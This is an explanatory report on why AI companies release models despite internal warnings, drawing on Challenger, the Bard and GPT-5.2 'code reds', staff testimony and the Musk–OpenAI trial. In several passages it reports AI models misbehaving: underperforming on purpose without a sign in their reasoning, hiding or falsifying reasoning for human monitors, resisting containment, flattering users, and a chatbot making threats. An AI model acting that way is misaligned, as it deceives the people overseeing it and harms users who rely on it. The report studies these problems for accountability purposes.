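The last step is a shift in the burden of proof. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets, and on that cold morning a seal failed and let hot gas escape.

Engineers had known about O-ring damage since the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design assumed that the rings would not erode. When engineers found erosion, they studied it, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they reviewed the evidence, accepted more, and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. People gradually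 come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, which allowed them to accept each new level of damage after a review. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

Richard Feynman, the former Manhattan Project physicist, served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He attacked the argument that a ring eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant engineers did not fully understand how the joint behaved.

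On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then met privately and overruled their engineers. A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

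They could not do so that night, because the rings had suffered damage on one of the warmest flights as well as on the coldest, which made their evidence look inconclusive. The commission later counted every flight, including those without damage, and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was only about 1 in 300. The engineers had a few hours to prepare and did not present that comparison. Under the usual rule, they would not have needed it, because Thiokol had no flight data to show that the boosters were safe in such cold.

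The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. In the hypothetical AI launch, the company breaks even at a 5% chance of failure, and its experts' estimates range from 3% to 8%. Neither the company nor objectors can show whether the risk is above or below 5%, so the launch goes ahead only if the burden of proof is on the objectors.

Vaughan chose a case she knew had ended in disaster, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Engineers accept many oddities that never cause an accident, and a developer that loosens a filter because it blocks harmless questions may simply be learning from experience. Such a change is easier to trust if someone set the new limit before seeing the results and can explain why exceeding the old one is safe.

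### Analysis that builds support

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson offers another reason why a company might write a careful risk analysis that could never have stopped a launch. In *The Irrational Organization* (1985), he argues that making a good decision and getting people to act on it require different things. A good decision involves comparing several options and their drawbacks, but people who have heard all the drawbacks may doubt the project and work on it half-heartedly. Organisations that want action therefore often consider a single option, focus on its advantages, and use analysis to build support for a choice they have already made.

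Brunsson thinks this can be sensible. A launch needs hundreds of people to work towards the same goal, and a company that reopened the question every week might never finish anything. His argument is weaker when outsiders suffer much of the harm, because the enthusiasm that helps the company finish a project also discourages employees from speaking up for those outsiders. An accurate risk report may come from either kind of process, but a report that compares launching now with launching in a month is better evidence of a real decision than one that discusses only how to launch safely.

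### Google's code red and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". They announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former employees. One of them said that before the code red, Google's own engineers had often struggled to access its most advanced models.

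Google probably brought Bard forward, but its original schedule is not public. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* described reports that Google had reassigned departments and rushed Bard out of development. Outsiders had expected a release in May. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that before Google changed its strategy, it had considered Bard too immature to show the public.

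Google's clearest cut was to its standard for release. It scored products on several measures of readiness. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that products might not need 99% on "fairness", its term for reducing bias, and that 80% or 85% might be enough. If the score is the proportion of checks a product passes, this would allow at least 15 times as many failures. Child safety still required 100%. Google's leaders also decided to call new products "experiments". Employees said this was meant to make the public more forgiving. This is close to what Vaughan described, except that Google lowered its standard in a single meeting, openly to release products faster.

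Google weighed the risks again before the launch. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in an evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai said that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former employee told Fox Business that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses. Google's Tulsee Doshi later told the US Senate that the company had applied its ethics reviews to generative AI and significantly expanded reviews of early-stage projects.

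The leaders' review came after Google had announced Bard. It changed the conditions of the launch but did not prevent it, as the momentum explanation predicts. Still, the leaders may have judged the risk correctly. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and some believed public feedback would improve it faster. Without the leaders' written reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders seriously considered waiting.

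### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

Three years later, OpenAI was the company under threat. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

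OpenAI denies that it brought the release forward. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the code red had helped with the model but had not determined the release date, according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that executives also denied that the release was a response to Gemini 3. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* noted that one tester had had access since November 25, six days before the code red memo. The model therefore existed before the code red, although OpenAI could still have changed the launch date after seeing Gemini 3.

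*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* repeated reports that some employees asked for more time to improve the model, and the Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled them. Mowshowitz pointed out that this might mean a reckless push, or only that three employees out of 25 wanted more time. The employees may also have wanted a better product rather than a safer one. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness in this release, but doubted that OpenAI could give every model proper safety attention if it launched one each month.

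The known cuts affected other products. OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). The company had been counting on several of these to help it break even by 2030. OpenAI quickly put aside plans it had invested heavily in, which is evidence against a simple theory of momentum. Its leaders could evidently stop a project when they thought they had good enough reason.

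OpenAI reported its assessment of GPT-5.2's risks in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the day of the launch. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. It concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested the model's hacking skills and tendency to deceive. Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. OpenAI does not discuss in the card whether a later launch would have been better.

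OpenAI also released the model with a known weakness. The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, did worse than its predecessor on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to its grading system but said others appeared to reflect a real decline, which it would investigate for future updates. The model still did better than a version from October. Comparing each model mainly with the previous one can hide gradual deterioration. If every monthly release scored 2% lower than the last, scores would fall by more than a fifth in a year, though each drop would look small. Fixed thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, help prevent this for the dangers they cover.

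In April 2026, OpenAI added chain-of-thought monitoring results showing that GPT-5.2 was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5. In tests of deliberate underperformance, it sometimes chose wrong answers with no sign in its reasoning that it was doing so. These results appeared more than four months after customers received the model. OpenAI may not have been able to produce them much sooner, because researchers published the test method only in the month of the launch.

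The riskiest part of the code red may have been an instruction about later versions of ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Greater reliance on such feedback had greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT, but it had also helped to make GPT-4o so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' mental illness. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of the problem. GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor on tests of self-harm and emotional reliance, but OpenAI had built most of that model before the memo, so those results do not show whether the new push was safe.

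### When moving fast is good strategy

Altman defended OpenAI's early responses to competitors in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*. He told Kantrowitz that the company responds much as a government should respond to a pandemic, when each step counts for more at the start than it would later. He called code reds "relatively low stakes" and fairly frequent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) quoted Mark Chen, the chief research officer, describing them as a way to focus on one topic, which would make a code red mainly a decision about what to stop doing.

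Google's recovery partly supports the argument. After its own code red, the company merged its AI divisions under Demis Hassabis, and by late 2025 its models matched or surpassed OpenAI's. Kahn and colleagues also describe embarrassments, including an image generator that depicted Vikings and Nazis as black. The reorganisation and the investment in research may have helped Google more than launching Bard in March 2023 instead of a few months later. A company can reassign staff quickly without lowering its standards for release.

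Speed can also be worth some loss of testing, but someone has to compare the two. In the hypothetical launch, suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the true risk of failure is 3% and a 30% chance that it is 8%. The average is 4.5%, so launching at once brings an expected gain of 10 units. If three weeks of testing would reveal the true risk, the company could launch only in the safer case, for an expected gain of 28 units. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay loses the company more than 18 units. A rival's strong new product might well push the loss above that, and launching at once would then be good strategy for the company. It might still be bad for the public. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) adds a race model in which competing firms release earlier than is best for society.

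The company is responding strategically if somebody estimated beforehand what it would lose by waiting, and if a bad enough test result would have changed the date. Its urgency should also fade when the threat does. Altman told Kantrowitz that Gemini 3 had not, so far, had the impact OpenAI feared. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by waiting, and a reason to reconsider the date of the second major update it had planned for late January. If its executives did reconsider, their decision would look like strategy even if they kept the date, but momentum would be the better explanation if they never raised the question.

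Frequent emergencies make it harder to tell an emergency pace from a normal one. Altman expects code reds once or twice a year for a long time, according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*. If each lasted eight weeks, like the one in December 2025, OpenAI would spend between 15% and 31% of every year under a code red. Staff who joined during one could easily mistake its pace for the company's normal speed, and a request for more testing time would then seem unusual.

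## What do people inside AI companies say moves them?

Company documents rarely record whether anyone seriously considered waiting, so journalists and researchers have asked the staff. Employees have given their reasons in private interviews, open letters and resignation posts. Most explain why they work on dangerous AI, not why their company launched a particular model, and the two reasons can differ. For example, a researcher may stay for the salary while the company's leaders release models because they fear a rival.

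### Off-the-record interviews

The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that she had interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies for about an hour each, off the record. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. She asked for their broad views on AI and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all said they had no idea what to advise. The vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years.

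Sun heard several reasons for building the technology anyway. Some researchers are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, and some think it will arrive whatever they do. Others want to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose work nobody needs. Sun also met a few influential people who did not care whether humans stayed in charge. One told her he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in control. She does not think this view is common inside the companies.

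People who fear joining an underclass are weighing their own interests, and this fear grows as they become more alarmed about AI. An engineer who expects AI to take most jobs has more reason to collect salary and equity now than one who expects little to change. Growing alarm among staff may therefore lead to few resignations. Believing that the technology is inevitable has a similar effect, because someone who thinks quitting would change nothing sees only what they would personally lose.

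Sun also describes a culture in which "doomer" is the lowest-status label, suggesting a pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. People gain status by building something disruptive, such as the start-up Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". She thinks this mainly affects careers, because impressionable young people will avoid jobs that require caution if it marks them as not being "a serious builder". Technical safety research seems to suffer less, in her view, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Her account supports the idea that professional identity shapes who enters the field, but it is weaker evidence about who approves a launch.

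People probably speak more freely off the record, but nobody else can check what they said. Sun's method is also better for finding out which motives exist than for measuring how common each is.

### Predictions from 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty gave a clear answer about whether companies would publicly deploy models capable of speeding up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six thought it was more complicated.

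Field then tagged the arguments that appeared in each transcript.

| Expected decision | Argument | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy publicly | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Deploy publicly | Government intervention | 7 |
| Deploy publicly | Business model and culture | 6 |
| Deploy publicly | Value of specialised outside uses | 4 |
| Deploy publicly | Knowledge will spread anyway | 3 |
| Keep internal | Protecting a competitive advantage | 12 |
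| Keep internal | Limited computing power | 10 |
| Keep internal | Security and preventing the spread of capabilities | 6 |

Participants were predicting what companies would do, and most did not work at one, so the ten transcripts in the first row cannot be counted as ten admissions of a financial motive. Many participants gave more than one argument. A start-up founder made the financial case most directly, saying the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that "holding a model back is expensive".

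The table lists money as a reason both to release a model and to withhold it, so a profit-seeking company could do either, depending on which was more profitable. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it better for a company to keep the model for itself. The "business model and culture" row is the closest to professional identity, since some participants said that certain leaders value openness for its own sake. But the row also covers how much a company depends on selling access to its models, so its count of six transcripts doesn't show how many people thought identity mattered.

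The sample was small and selective. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most of the 25 who took part had published on related topics or been personally recommended. Field did the tagging alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such models for themselves or governments, which suggests that the totals depend on how a reader defines the categories.

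### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in full. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private.

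Coxon thought they continued for different reasons at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Those at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that a private company should not take. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

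If Coxon is right, better proof of the danger might change minds at OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff already accept the danger and would instead need proof that their rivals were holding back.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He clarified that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This suggests motivated reasoning about competitors.

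Some critics thought Coxon had too little experience to judge. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Even four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, and Coxon's job was to train models, not to approve launches. But he had worked at both companies he was comparing. He had also arrived with a favourable view of Anthropic, which he joined partly for its reputation for safety, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

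Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This is a personal estimate, and other researchers put the risk far lower. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

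Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible competitors. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". He said he does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making a catastrophe less likely.

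According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei told CNN five days after Coxon resigned that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger argues that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's proposal for pacing AI did not involve halting training. Coxon left, Hubinger and Marks stayed to work on safety, and Amodei kept running the company. Fear of AI alone cannot explain these different choices. Their views of what rivals would do, and of how much good they could do from inside, probably mattered too.

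### How widespread the doubts are

Marks did not say how many colleagues wanted to slow down, but signatures on the July 2026 letter asking the US government to help build tools for pacing AI give a rough indication. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints an early count by Andrew Trask, who found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI division, DeepMind. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

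These figures could understate concern, because many employees may not have seen the letter or felt free to sign it. They could also overstate opposition to releases, since the signatories asked only for preparations in case a slowdown became necessary. Some went further in their own statements. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

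Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. The models had become hard to contain or control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

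OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In these responses, neither company said what evidence would stop a launch.

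The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people are more worried. Both may be right if Marks meant senior researchers, or if executives worry in private but act in ways that make their staff doubt it. Anonymous sources make it hard to tell how many people hold each view. Mills's account is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but weaker evidence of what most people there think.

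If the companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders will struggle to learn why, because a company that withheld a model to stay ahead of its rivals would have a strong incentive to say it did so for safety. In the 2025 interviews, twice as many transcripts mentioned competitive advantage as mentioned security.

### When people misreport their own reasons

Employees who answer honestly can still be wrong about what moves them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their choices and instead give a reason that seems plausible. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their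 reasons, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

In a release decision, the equivalent of position might be a date already in the calendar or the order in which questions come up at a meeting. Someone swayed by either might sincerely give benefits to patients or the threat from China as the reason. The fact that employees don't mention momentum is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't influence them.

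Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who had only read about a situation often guessed the same reasons that participants gave. This is a problem for testimony from AI companies, because outsiders already give much the same reasons. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the 2025 interviews, told Canadian MPs that developers think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and that they want to make "tons of money", according to openparliament.ca. He said some also want to usher in a new species. His list resembles Sun's, and they may both be right, but the people they spoke to may have been repeating an explanation common in the industry.

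Later psychologists disputed how much the stockings experiment shows. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair, because each shopper saw only one arrangement and the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, a shopper who said "this pair seemed slightly nicer" was accurately describing the comparison that settled the choice, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last.

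Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking about while they do a task, but are more likely to make errors when asked afterwards to explain why they did it. An engineer may therefore reliably report which test results the launch team discussed, even if she is wrong about which one persuaded her. Notes she wrote during the meeting would be better evidence than an interview a year later.

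### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

Interviews with current staff leave out the people who have already resigned in protest, and each such resignation leaves the remaining staff more in agreement. Before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma also left Anthropic with a warning. Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

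In a fast-growing company, hiring can reduce the proportion of employees who object to its releases more than resignations do. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees object, and the company then hires 200 people, of whom 20 object. If nobody leaves, the proportion of objectors falls from 20% to 13%. If ten of the original objectors also resign, it falls to 10%. Most of that drop comes from hiring, so it can't be seen in resignation letters.

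Anthropic tries to choose recruits for their motives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on its hiring describes a culture interview that every candidate must go through. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

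Such questions may screen out people who care mainly about money, but candidates also learn from them what to say. Some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. An employee who later tells a researcher that the mission comes first may be sincere, but the company has selected people who can say so convincingly. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

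People also choose employers partly by their views on AI. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because he cared about safety, and others have probably done the same. Each such move leaves OpenAI with fewer worried employees and Anthropic with more. This could explain the different attitudes he noticed and the higher proportion of Anthropic employees who signed the July letter, even if neither company changed anyone's views. Field and colleagues heard about a similar process in academia, where "deep believers" in powerful AI leave for the leading companies.

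Selection does not always leave a company with employees who agree. Some worried people stay because they think they can reduce the danger, as Marks does. A company can therefore keep employees who fear its technology while losing those who think working there is wrong. Surveys of the remaining staff might then find both great alarm about the risks and broad support for continuing.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

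Testimony is more convincing when people who don't believe it would be unlikely to give it. Suppose 2% of frightened employees would give up unvested equity and resign in public, but only 0.1% of other employees would. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee is frightened, such a resignation raises the probability to about 95%. Signing a popular letter requires much less sacrifice. If 20% of frightened employees and 10% of the others would sign, a signature raises the probability only to 67%.

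The equity Coxon lost is therefore good evidence that he meant what he wrote. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, and his loss weakens that suspicion too. The sacrifice was real, but its size is hard to measure because he kept his OpenAI equity and gained a very large audience.

Hubinger and Marks took a different risk by contradicting their employer's reassuring image while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The risk may have been small, because Amodei agreed with much of Coxon's warning within days. Of the two reasons Marks gave, his admission of commercial incentives is more credible than his claim that rivals are less responsible, because the claim flatters Anthropic. He was, however, describing AI developers in general.

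Companies' calls for restraint are weak evidence of their motives, because companies sacrifice little by making them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company would give better evidence by supporting such a law, knowing it could delay its own next launch, than by publishing another warning.

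Even a statement that requires personal sacrifice shows only what the speaker believes. Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger or about why his colleagues continue. He knew his own reasons for leaving better than their reasons for staying. By the dates he gives, he had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks when it launched Fable 5, and he has not claimed to know why the company released it.

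## What happened when models were released despite internal warnings or skipped reviews?

Employees who explain their motives in interviews and resignation posts rarely discuss particular launches. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI provides some of that detail, because former executives and directors had to answer questions about several launches under oath. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury rejected it in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care over its models, because the jury wasn't asked to decide that.

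Much of the testimony concerned November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Several of the incidents she and her colleagues had in mind were releases. The evidence about them comes from sworn testimony and messages executives wrote at the time, but some claims are only allegations by Musk's lawyers.

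### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview" and said it wanted feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Developers could already pay to use similar models, and OpenAI had demonstrated a much stronger one, GPT-4, to its board that summer. ChatGPT made existing technology easier to use but added little to its capabilities, so staff had some reason to consider the launch minor.

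The company did not tell its board in advance. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's courtroom coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But Toner, who does not have those ties, gave a similar account. Both women complained about the lack of communication, and neither is reported to have said that the board would have stopped the launch.

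Documents from the months before the launch show that OpenAI was rushing. On September 30, 2022, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management that she apparently shared with him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her description of "constant panic" and a "do-everything and do it fast" approach. Murati also wrote that the company's main goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there.

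Musk's lawyers attributed that figure to Microsoft, stating in a filing quoted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, that the company had demanded $100 million in revenue before it would commit its next $10 billion. Murati's document is good evidence that the target existed, but the link to Microsoft's money comes from the lawyers' account.

In 2022, OpenAI's leaders were also worried about a rival, Stability AI, which published its models openly. Heath reproduces texts in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati replied that OpenAI should bring its technology to as many people as possible, which would also help it keep its lead. But she objected to rushing something out within weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour about Stability.

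The texts were not about ChatGPT, but The New York Times reported in February 2023 that executives had ordered the chatbot about two weeks before its launch, partly because they feared a competitor would release one first and partly to collect feedback to improve GPT-4.

Altman later told the jury in the Musk trial that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). In March 2024, OpenAI had announced that an outside law firm's review found that his firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can object to learning of a launch from Twitter even if they think the product is safe.

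ChatGPT's success prompted Google's code red and turned OpenAI into a consumer business. The release also led some directors to lose trust in Altman. Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire him, agreed under oath that his failure to inform the board about ChatGPT was one of the incidents behind the decision.

Momentum explains this launch best, since OpenAI apparently chose the date out of fear of a rival's chatbot. Professional identity may have contributed, because a research laboratory that regularly publishes demonstrations would not think to ask permission for another. A desire for revenue fits less well, since the product was free to use and expensive to run, although a popular demonstration could attract investors. The launch is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI carefully weighed ChatGPT's effects on the world before releasing it, because the directors, who were responsible for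 its mission of benefiting humanity, had no chance to consider them. Staff may have assessed the risks without the directors, but they would have missed the largest effect, the race that followed.

### GPT-4 in India and a disputed safety review

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but it had not reviewed this one. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on the risks of advanced AI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the model did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her worry resembles the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA,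 since a company that skips one review without harm will find the next easier to skip.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman, and they had trouble finding out which other reviews had taken place. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Altman told them that winter that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that both matters contributed to the firing. She was under oath, but she mostly just answered yes to questions worded by Musk's lawyer.

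Reports of the test do not give Microsoft's reason for going ahead. When The New York Times asked about it in 2024, Microsoft first denied having used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small Bing test had mixed in results from an early version without the safety board's prior approval. If the denial was an honest mistake, few people at Microsoft can have thought of the test as an important decision.

Microsoft released a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to the general public in early 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Nobody knows whether an earlier review of the Indian test would have caught this behaviour.

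A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then made sure the model went through the safety board. The report does not name the model, but other evidence in the case identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo.

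In front of the jury, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on charities, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer was giving his opinion on assumed facts that Molo still had to prove (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that the review took place, which contradicts the first assumption.

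| Person | Statement about GPT-4 Turbo | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman's claim about the legal department was untrue, and the model went through review | Sworn; she spoke to Altman and Kwon |
| Sutskever | His memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about the review | Sworn; screenshots and information from Murati |
| McCauley | Altman's claim was a factor in his firing | Sworn; screenshots |
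| Molo | Altman released the model without review | Lawyer's assumption |

Several people made the accusation against Altman, but most of the evidence came from Murati. Sutskever says in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that all the screenshots in this part of his 52-page memo came from her and that he never spoke to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he replied, "I don't know." He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed the review, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His testimony therefore adds little to Murati's account. If she misunderstood Altman, the directors who relied on her screenshots would have made the same mistake.

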